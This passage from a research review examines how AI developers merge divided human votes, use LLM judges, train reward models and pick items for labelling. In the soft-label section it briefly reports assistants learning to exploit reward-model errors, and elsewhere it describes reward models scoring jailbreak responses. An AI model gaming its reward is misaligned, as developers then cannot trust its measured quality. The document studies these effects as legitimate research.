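where each term is the share of ratings in that part of the scale. The index is 1 when half the people choose the low end and half the high end. For comments with an observed index near 1, the networks predicted about 0.4. They could separate comments with no opposition from those with some, but they underestimated the sharpest splits. A good predictor should also give less extreme values than a handful of ratings, because some of the observed splits are due to chance. Zhang and Çöltekin mention this kind of noise, along with differences between annotators that no text could reveal.

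More votes per item make it easier to tell chance variation in the votes from a model's errors. ChaosNLI, a dataset about how people draw inferences from sentences, has 100 human labels for each item. In two of its tasks, MNLI and SNLI, people judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, they choose which of two explanations better connects two observations.

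Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models from ten developers label 1,000 items from each task. They treated the proportion of models choosing each label as a predicted vote share and compared it with the proportion of people. They then calculated the panel's *effective size*, which is the number of independent human votes that would estimate the shares with the same squared error. If J is the expected squared error from a single human vote, averaged over items, then the error from m votes is J / m. A panel with an average squared error of E is therefore worth

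m = J / E

human votes.

| Task | One judge, on average | All 32 judges | Ceiling with more such judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.0 votes | 2.3 votes | 2.4 votes |
| SNLI | 1.3 votes | 3.8 votes | 4.0 votes |
| αNLI | 1.2 votes | 3.4 votes | 3.7 votes |

The figures for one judge follow from the published errors and ceilings. Doubling the panel to 64 judges would add at most about a tenth of a vote.

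The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. For a panel of k judges, the expected squared error is

E(k) = c + (w − c) / k

where w is the average squared error of one judge and c measures how far two judges' errors on the same item point in the same direction. As k grows, the second term disappears and c remains. On MNLI, w is about 0.43 and c about 0.19, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would keep more than 40% of one judge's error.

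For example, if 60% of people vote for A on an item and every judge picks A, the panel predicts 100% and its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. One human vote has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The panel is therefore worth 0.24 / 0.16 = 1.5 human votes, however many judges it has.

A panel of judges that unanimously picks an answer is worth t / (1 − t) human votes, where t is the share of people who prefer that answer. The panel is worth one vote when people are evenly split, nine when 90% agree with it and 19 when 95% do. Unanimous judges can therefore replace many people on items where most people agree, as long as the judges pick the majority's answer. If they all pick an answer that only 10% of people prefer, the panel is worth a ninth of a vote.

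The results apply to models that give one label each, with randomness set to zero. Asking each model for a percentage might produce better estimates, as it did in Ni and colleagues' experiments. The inference tasks also differ from preferences, but a different panel of 32 judges did no better on a more subjective task, judging whether online comments were toxic. On 1,000 comments with at least 50 human votes each, that panel was worth about 1.5 votes.

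Choosing the judges carefully helped more than adding judges. On MNLI, Li and colleagues put together a panel of five that was worth about 2.5 votes, slightly more than all 32 judges together. They built it by replacing two of the five most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different errors. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

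### When the judges are wrong together

A panel's vote share can be a bad estimate because the judges agree too much on contested items, or because they agree on an answer that most people reject. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examined the second problem using nine models and 1,000 MNLI items, counting the most common of each item's 100 human labels as the correct answer. The judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made their errors independently.

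The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and on 29 of these most people had chosen something else. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, counting those where they gave different wrong answers. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges also shared a bias toward calling a statement a contradiction when it wasn't one, which accounted for about half the errors on those 51 items.

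People may have been divided on some of the items, but human disagreement doesn't explain most of the judges' shortfall. Kohli compared the judges with simulated panels whose members were less accurate on the items that divided people, but otherwise independent. That lower accuracy explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI when the simulation used three levels of difficulty, and at most about a third on any of the three ChaosNLI tasks when it used ten.

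Kohli summarises the overlap in errors as a number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI, φ was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones and limits any number of similar judges to about 2.6. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine were equivalent to 2.0. These figures count independent judges of similar quality, so they can't be converted directly into Li and colleagues' human votes.

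Agreement among judges can therefore come from shared standards that people don't hold. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that five judges and three people gave to 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores.

| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
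|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, against checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In every row, judges agreed with one another more than with people. Mukherjee and colleagues class only task quality as objective. On that measure, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement between two people, compared with 58% and 66% on the other two measures. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement does not separate the measures as clearly. It was 0.11 for both task quality and hallucinations, and 0.15 for linguistic acceptability. The claim that judges fit people worse on subjective questions therefore holds relative to human agreement, and it rests on a single objective measure. Whether a response contains made-up content is arguably a factual question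 too.

Averaging more judges helped, but not enough to match a third person on the two measures that Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective. For linguistic acceptability, their projections imply that an unlimited panel of similar judges would have a correlation of 0.40 with the average of two people, compared with 0.43 for a third person. For hallucinations, the figures are 0.43 and 0.44. These gaps are small, and five judges are very few to base such a projection on. On task quality, two judges averaged together already agreed with the people slightly better than a third person did.

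The gap was wider in their preference data, where kappa on 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The researchers had only one merged human label per answer or pair, so nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects disagreement among the people.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in AI responses, compared eight model judges with human labels. The judges agreed with one another 73% of the time, but their majority vote matched the human label (A, B or tie) only about half the time. A small judge trained on human preferences did better than the panel, so human votes on other items supplied information that pooling the untrained judges could not.

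Vague wording and borderline cases are hard for both models and people, which helps explain why models often disagree on the same items as people do. The size and direction of a split among people also depend on who they are and what they want, which the item may not reveal. Because models share much of their training, they can all apply the same mistaken standard without disagreeing.

Disagreement among models is therefore a more reliable sign that people are divided than agreement among models is a sign that people share their answer. If a developer had sent people only the MNLI items on which Kohli's nine judges disagreed, people would have labelled 681 of the 1,000 items. They would have missed 29 items on which the judges all gave the same answer but most people chose a different one.

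## What is lost when several votes are merged into one label?

Models often fail to predict how divided people are, so a developer who needs the vote share has to collect several human votes on an item. Most training pipelines then reduce those votes to a majority label, which discards the size of the minority.

### Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight, so someone who clicks at random counts as much as someone who reads both responses carefully. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, describes the common refinement of weighting annotators by their estimated reliability.

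The best-known way to estimate reliability is a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to deal with errors in clinical records. It assumes that every item has a true answer that nobody observes. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability that they answer A when the truth is A and when the truth is B. A developer who knew the true answers could fill in the tables by counting, and one who knew the tables could work out the probable answers. Since the developer starts with neither, the procedure alternates between them:

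1. Take the majority label on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with the provisional answers to fill in their error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer on every item, so that votes from more accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This handles carelessness well. Someone who clicks at random matches the provisional answers about half the time, so step 3 gives their votes almost no weight.

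The method deals badly with annotators whose preferences consistently differ from the majority's. Suppose five annotators vote on 100 items and all agree on 70. The other 30 each compare a warm response with a blunt one, and three annotators always choose the warm response while two always choose the blunt one. The majority label is "warm" on all 30, so step 2 gives the three an accuracy of 100% and the two an accuracy of 70%. If we round the 100% down to 99% to leave some room for error, step 3 puts the probability that "warm" is correct above 99.99%, although only 60% of the votes were for it. On a new item where two of the three are absent, the blunt response wins the vote by two to one, but the model still gives "warm" a probability of 95%.

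Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model both treat a dissenting vote as a mistake about a fact. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the Dawid-Skene model as designed to "explain away inconsistencies of individual annotators". The paper also uses the model's final probabilities as soft labels. These measure how likely an answer is to be correct rather than what share of annotators chose it, so a minority that is merely outvoted disappears from them.

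### What merging costs when people share a preference

Merging also loses information when annotators share a preference and differ only through error or indifference. Cheng, Asi and Duchi calculated how much in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, revised 2026). Like Shen and colleagues, they predict each vote from a weighted sum of an item's features. A developer collects m votes on each of n items and estimates the weights from either all the votes or one majority label per item.

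The direction of the weights sets the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from predicting one answer to predicting the other, and the length of the weights sets how confident the predictions are.

| | Trained on all votes | Trained on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed formula for votes is right | Variance of the boundary falls as 1/m; confidence is correct | Variance falls as 1/√m; confidence is inflated by a factor that grows as √m |
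| The assumed formula is wrong | Variance stops falling as m grows; confidence is off by a roughly constant factor | Variance still falls as 1/√m; confidence is inflated as before |

With the right formula, going from one vote per item to 16 makes the boundary about 16 times as precise if the developer uses all the votes, but only about four times as precise with majority labels. A majority label adds little information about an item on which 80% of people agree, because it would almost always come out the same way. With m votes per item, the majority is in doubt only on items whose vote share is within about 1/√m of one half, and these make up about 1/√m of a typical dataset. The label reflects all m votes on those items but adds almost nothing on the rest, so merging m votes into one label leaves only about as much information as √m separate votes.

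Merging votes into a majority label inflates the model's confidence. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five votes is A 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 votes is A 85% of the time. A model trained on those labels learns to predict 68% or 85%. Nobody can correct this from the labels alone, because 25-vote majorities when 60% of people prefer A look the same as single votes when 85% do. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that a developer can't recover the true level of confidence from majority labels without also knowing how many people voted and how their votes depend on the features.

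Individual votes can work less well than majority labels when the assumed formula is wrong. Suppose some annotators click at random, so that the vote share never rises above 90% even on the easiest items. Then no weights in the logistic formula fit both the close items and the easy ones, and each item adds a small error to the estimate. More votes on the same items measure that mismatch more precisely but don't remove it, because it averages out only over more items. Majority labels avoid the problem by keeping only which side of one half the vote share falls on. A developer can also estimate how each annotator's votes depend on the features and then train on all the votes, which restores the 1/m rate.

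This defence of majority labels assumes that everyone leans towards the same response on each item, though some do so more reliably than others. It doesn't include a group that consistently prefers blunt answers, for example, so it can't be used to predict how merging votes would affect such a group.

When nearly all items are close to an even split, majority labels locate the boundary between the two choices almost as well as individual votes do, because the majority could easily have gone either way on nearly all of them. As close splits become rarer, merging the votes loses more information about the boundary. In both cases, merging also makes a model's confidence less accurate.

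Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on photographs. For 108 pictures of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels each, training on all the labels gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions than training on one merged label per picture. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 human labels each, they at first saw little difference, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. The difference appeared when they kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed.

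Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained a larger neural network on the same images. Its accuracy was 85.7% with majority labels and 86.9% with soft labels that kept the proportions of the votes. The log loss in predicting those proportions differed much more, at 0.73 and 0.51, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the damage from merging the votes. Softening every majority label by the same fixed amount recovered less than half of the difference in log loss. The network evidently learned from the votes which images were ambiguous, as well as to be less confident overall.

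The main result is that giving the network one randomly drawn vote per image on each pass through the data worked as well as giving it the full proportions of votes. With only five votes per image, single votes did slightly better (0.56 against 0.59, where lower is better). Developers who have individual votes can therefore use them with the ordinary training method.

### Reward models on divided items

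Preferences are a harder case than photographs. In theory, a reward model trained on individual votes should predict the vote share. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*. They used the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets to train reward models based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate training example. They then examined the models' scores on 500 new items from each dataset.

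On MultiPref items where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on all votes. Training on all votes also made the model less confident on diverging items. Zhang and colleagues report that, with either kind of training, the models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging items as on agreed ones. A model that instead predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for each response showed a similar pattern after training on merged labels. Its ratings for the two responses differed by 1.57 points where people agreed and by 1.34 points where people strongly preferred opposite responses.

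Their measure somewhat exaggerates this decisiveness. It records the probability of whichever response the model favours, so it is never below 50%. If the true share is 50% and a model's predictions are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the measure averages 60% even though the model favours neither response on average.

A second test avoids this problem by measuring how well a model can pick out the divided items. Its metric is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided item as more divisive than a randomly chosen item from the comparison group. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two reward scores as a sign of a divided item.

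They also built two kinds of distributional reward model, which predict a range of opinions about each response. One predicts a mean and a variance for the reward. The other predicts the proportion of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5, and flags a response as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | Finding divided items: MultiPref | Finding divided items: HelpSteer2 | Matching annotators' choices: MultiPref | Matching annotators' choices: HelpSteer2 |
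|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Distribution of ratings | not tested | 0.648 | not tested | 65.9% |

The rating model scored 0.648, 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry model trained on all votes, but it still gets the order wrong about 35% of the time. It also matched annotators' choices slightly less often.

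Keeping the votes made almost no difference to the Bradley-Terry models, which suggests that the main obstacle is giving each response a single score. A small gap between two scores may mean that people are split or that nobody minds which response they get, and the model can't represent which is true. The training data may also be too small, because a model that hasn't learned to tell items people disagree on from items they agree on does best by predicting the average for both.

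### Would soft labels or a predicted variance help?

Later tests of soft labels in reward modelling have had mixed results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models on four datasets with split votes and tested them on two benchmarks that count one response in each pair as correct. The table gives accuracy for two of the datasets.

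| Trained on | Labels and model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance, soft labels | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, soft labels | 78.7% | 60.3% |

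Soft labels did better than majority labels in three of the four comparisons and clearly worse in the other. Training the model to predict a variance as well had no consistent benefit. Fang and colleagues attribute this to missing information in the data, since a large, disputed difference in reward can produce the same votes as a small one. If the difference between two responses averages 1 with a standard deviation of 4, about 60% of people will prefer the first response, the same share as if it averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1.

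One method adds "anchor labels", which record whether each response on its own passes a low and a high standard of quality. With anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on RewardBench rose to 80.4% after training on MultiPref and 83.8% after training on HelpSteer3. On PPE-P, the MultiPref version scored 58.2%, lower than with plain soft labels. The comparison models had no anchor labels, so the gains may come from DeepSeek's judgments of quality rather than from a better account of disagreement. Anchors from human annotators would test the idea better.

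Soft labels had a clearer advantage when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train an assistant. Assistants trained with majority labels or the plain mean-and-variance model soon got worse as they learned to exploit errors in the reward, while those trained with soft-label Bradley-Terry maintained their quality better. The researchers measured quality with another reward model, so this result doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers.

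*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with a distribution over ratings, and reports gains of 2.9% to 7.4% on reward-model benchmarks. It argues that the distribution can represent disagreement because it can have two peaks. Benchmark accuracy doesn't test this, since a model can pick the right response more often even if its predicted spread is unrelated to how people vote.

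### Judges that always choose a winner

The same loss of information affects evaluation. Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge the standard prompt from the Chatbot Arena project, which allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner on only 43% of the items that most people called ties. But it named one on 76% of the items where people strongly preferred opposite responses, about as often as on the items where people agreed (73%).

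The judge also leaned consistently one way on divided items. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, it favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. In a separate comparison on ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that answered several readings of the question and 6.9 to responses that asked the user what they meant. Both approaches can be reasonable, but an assistant that asks for clarification would score lower.

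Zhang and colleagues checked whether this affects WildBench, a published benchmark in which an LLM judge scores responses to real user requests. They read the 50 prompts that their rating model ranked as most divisive. In 21, some assistants complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. An assistant asked for clarification on six of these, and lost on five of the six.

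They recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the judge from rewarding one side of a real disagreement, but it would leave the assistant's behaviour on those prompts untested. A developer could instead keep the prompts and compare the judge's verdicts with human vote shares.

### What pooled votes add up to

A reward model has to turn votes on many pairs into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking results when the votes depend on something the reward model never sees, which they call *hidden context*. The annotator's identity is the most obvious example, since developers usually pool votes anonymously. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*:

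BC(a) = the average, over the other responses b, of the probability that a random voter prefers a to b

The Borda count, a voting rule, can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, while everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so a reward model trained on individual votes scores B highest. If the developer first merges the votes on each pair into one majority label, A wins both its comparisons and scores highest, so the assistant learns to give a different answer. Some people would prefer A because it is most people's favourite, and others would prefer B because nobody ranks it last.

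Neither method records how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American programme for students on low incomes. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers, in which 80% of users are well off and 20% are on low incomes.

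| Response | Benefit to a well-off student | Benefit to a low-income student | Borda count | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Interview advice | 9 | 4 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Explains the grant | 8 | 30 | 0.2 | 12.4 |

The reward model ranks the grant response last, although it has the highest average benefit. Well-off students lose two points if the assistant explains the grant instead of giving essay advice, while low-income students gain 25. If the grant were worth only 6 points to low-income students, the votes would be the same, but the response's average benefit would be 7.6 and it would belong in last place. No training method can distinguish these two cases from the votes alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always recover the order of average benefits, however many the developer collects.

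The two rankings agree when hidden context makes the value of every response vary independently and in the same way, which is roughly what people mean by noise. They differ when some people care far more about one response than about the others.

Not everyone would call the Borda result wrong. Adding up benefits requires a common scale for different people's needs, and there is no agreed one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking annotators how strongly they feel would supply some of the missing information, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate. The Borda count already has a similar problem, because voters can sometimes help their favourite by misreporting how they rank its rivals.

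The hidden context can also be the instructions that annotators followed. Anthropic's early preference data combined votes for the more helpful response with votes for the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A model trained on the combined votes scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness votes. They then trained a model that predicted a distribution of scores and judged each response by the bottom 1% of that distribution. This model scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The distribution helped only when combined with this cautious rule, since without it the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time.

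### From a vote share to one behaviour

Even if a reward model predicts vote shares perfectly, an assistant trained with it may not reflect them. If 60% of people prefer the warm response, that response scores higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards giving warm answers nearly every time. Researchers call this *preference collapse*.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed something similar in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs without a reward model. They used small, old models and artificial conversations based on opinion polls. During training, the models increasingly favoured responses that expressed the most common opinion and increasingly disfavoured those that expressed the least common one. Much of this follows arithmetically, because a model that becomes more likely to choose A over B must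 become less likely to choose B over A. Yao and colleagues avoid the conflict by having the model first predict an opinion, with each opinion predicted about as often as it occurs in the group, and then write a response that fits it.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose using a small set of reward models instead of one. If 60% of annotators prefer the warm response, about 60% of the reward models should score it higher. The developer then trains one assistant with each reward model, and can show users several answers, let them choose an assistant, or pick one at random in proportion to its share. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of annotators. Their sets matched vote shares better than any single reward model whose scores were counted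 only as a vote for one side, but this is a weak baseline because such a model represents a 60% majority as 100%.

The method works without a record of who cast each vote, and it can't reconstruct one from the vote shares, because many different mixtures of people would produce the same shares. A developer who wants to know whether the people who like blunt answers also dislike long ones has to record which annotator cast each vote.

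### Who votes

The merged label on a contested item can depend on whom the developer happened to recruit. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another prefer the warm response to the blunt one. If the first group makes up 80% of the annotators, the expected vote share for "warm" is 62% and the label will usually be "warm". If it makes up 20%, the share is 38% and the label will usually be "blunt". On a consensus item where the groups' rates are 97% and 91%, the same change in recruitment moves the share only from 96% to 92%. More votes from the same pool don't remove this dependence, because they only measure that pool's preference more precisely.

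Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the choice of annotators affects a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to a shared set of prompts about gender. In a regression that adjusted for other characteristics, men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

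The choice of whose ratings to train on had measurable but modest effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times that difference. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

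These scores came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. It is a reasonable check on toxicity, but its scores for emotional awareness are hard to interpret. If Black and White participants differ in what they consider emotionally aware, a model trained on Black participants' ratings could suit them better and still get a lower score when judged by different standards.

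Ali and colleagues also compared ways of merging the ratings, and these made a bigger difference than the choice of group.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings, which also reduces them to one number, did almost as well as keeping them all, seemingly because the average reflects everyone's rating. A majority is also a poor summary here, because each response had only about three ratings on a five-point scale, and all three could easily differ. The method in the last row did worst partly because it leaves little data to train on. The experiment measures how much each method lowers toxicity,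 not how faithfully it represents the people who voted.

Other studies find little effect of background. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people to choose between actions in each everyday situation it presented. Its 550 annotators were mostly in the United States and Britain, and their tendency to choose actions that showed a given trait was consistent across demographic groups. Such an average could still hide differences on particular items. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained models to predict individuals' judgments of subjective texts, found no relevant association between annotators' backgrounds and their labels.

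These findings are compatible with those of Ali and colleagues, whose participants also disagreed a great deal within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group compared. Balancing a panel by gender, ethnicity and politics is sensible on topics where those groups are known to differ, but it doesn't guarantee a representative range of tastes, because people who match on every recorded trait may still want different answers from an assistant.

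### When one answer is the right target

For some items, a reward model should not learn the vote share. If half the annotators miss a factual error, a soft label of 50% trains it to treat the error as a matter of taste, when the developer wants the answer of those who noticed it. The Dawid-Skene model can help if the people who catch this error have also been more accurate on other items. In an experiment with artificial annotators and known correct answers, Cheng and colleagues found that its merged labels trained a better classifier than majority labels did. Training on the Dawid-Skene probabilities worked better still, and training directly on all the individual labels worked best.

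*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a case where soft labels did harm. The researchers trained models to judge single steps in mathematical solutions. To estimate whether a step was correct, they had a model complete the solution from that step eight times. After they filtered out unreliable examples, yes-or-no labels worked substantially better than soft labels, which gave the proportion of successful completions. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so labeling a correct step 0.7 only adds noise to the training. No people voted in this experiment, but the argument applies equally to human votes on questions with a correct answer.

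A single target also makes sense when the assistant must behave the same way for everyone. A company may decide that its assistant should refuse a certain request even if most annotators would like an answer. The votes can inform that decision, but once the company has made it, training on a 60-40 split would only make the assistant less consistent. A buyer who needs only the majority's choice on each item also loses little by merging the votes, as long as nobody later reads the reward model's output as a vote share.

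Different uses call for different ways of merging the same votes. A developer who stores each vote with an anonymous annotator number can apply the Dawid-Skene model to factual items, keep the share of votes for each option on matters of taste, and change the method later. None of this is possible with only majority labels, so Cheng and colleagues argue that published datasets should include the original labels.

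## Does asking people only about the hard cases work?

A developer who can pay for human votes on only a few items has to choose those items before anyone votes. *Active learning* uses a model's own predictions to guide that choice. On preference data, it has done better than random selection in some experiments and worse in others. In its best-known success, people mostly corrected a model's mistakes and did little to measure how divided opinion was.

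### What the selection rules look for

The oldest rule is to pick the items whose predicted vote share is nearest 50%. Picking the pairs with the smallest gap in reward score is the same rule, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap of zero into a prediction of 50%.

Two other rules need several predictions per item, which a developer can get by training several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The developer can then pick the items on which the predictions differ most, or treat each prediction as one possible vote share and calculate the expected information with the earlier formula. The table applies these rules to invented predictions for the nervous presenter, the two translations, and the padded answer that a model wrongly expects people to like.

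| Item | Share for A predicted by four models | Distance of the average from 50% | Standard deviation of the predictions | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter (people split evenly) | 49%, 50%, 50%, 51% | 0 points | 0.7 points | Under 0.001 bits |
| Translations (nearly everyone agrees) | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 0 points | 45 points | 0.71 bits |
| Padded answer (95% prefer A) | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 45 points | 0 points | 0 bits |

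The nearest-to-50% rule ranks the presenter and the translations equally, so it doesn't distinguish a known even split from ignorance. The other two rules do, but only if the models give percentages. If each model just named a winner, the panel would split on both. A developer who sends people the items on which LLM judges disagree can therefore make the same mistake. None of the rules would send the padded answer to people.

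*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their own uncertainty, likewise treats uncertainty about the scores as ignorance, separate from the randomness of individual votes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) targets this ignorance when it explores, choosing comparisons by the variance of the predicted win probability. Such rules depend on good estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared existing estimates on three preference datasets and found that their performance varied by dataset.

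Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine closeness with ignorance. They calculate a confidence interval for each pair's score gap and pick the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

If the estimated gap is zero for both the presenter and the translations, but the interval's half-width is 0.4 for the presenter and 4 for the translations, the rule picks the translations. It gives a negative value to any pair whose interval excludes zero, because the model can already predict which response most people prefer.

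Their theory shows how many votes this can save. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true gap of 1, so 73% of people prefer one response, and the remaining pair has a gap of 0.1, so 52.5% do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that measures every gap equally well needs about 10,000 votes to identify the majority preference in every pair, while their rule needs about 200. But about half of those 200 votes go to the near-tie, which most people buying labels would do better to leave unsettled.

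### Against a random choice

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on recorded human votes from Anthropic's preference data, training only a small scoring layer on top of a fixed language model. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule produced the most accurate reward model. The nearest-to-50% rule improved slowly at first but eventually came close to the same accuracy. In a simulation with 100 pairs, the nearest-to-50% rule did worse than every other method, including random selection. It kept choosing from 40 close pairs that all differed in the same respect, so the labels gave little information about the other qualities that affected preferences.

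*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) selects for novelty by picking the pairs whose calculated effects on the assistant's parameters differ most from those of pairs already labelled. Choosing 50 pairs out of 3,000 in each round, it beat random selection with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on summaries and on long answers to questions. No people voted during the experiment. A reward model trained on earlier human votes both supplied the labels and scored the finished assistants, so the result shows that the method learns that reward model's preferences efficiently. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform about equally on very noisy datasets, which would limit the benefit where votes are least predictable.

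A rival rule in their tests relied partly on large predicted gaps and did worse than random selection on one of the models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule more thoroughly. The rule first picks the prompts on which the assistant's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it did worse than random selection on a small Qwen model.

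The rule did have one advantage, which was to protect a small model's general accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With the selection rule, its accuracy hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for stronger models. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern assistant needs little adjustment and that its own newly generated answers already make informative pairs. They tested one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges, so the result may not hold for human votes or larger models.

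*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing which two answers to put in a pair. Thirty language models answered each prompt, each rule picked two of the answers, and an LLM judge chose the better one. Every rule produced one pair per prompt, about 60,000 in all. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for assistants and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

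| How the rule picks the two answers | Assistant trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest range of plausible vote shares | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that both look strong | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Picking the most uncertain pairs was worse than random selection for training an assistant and about equal to it for training a reward model. Picking pairs with a large gap beat random selection for both. An assistant trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these large-gap pairs was better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

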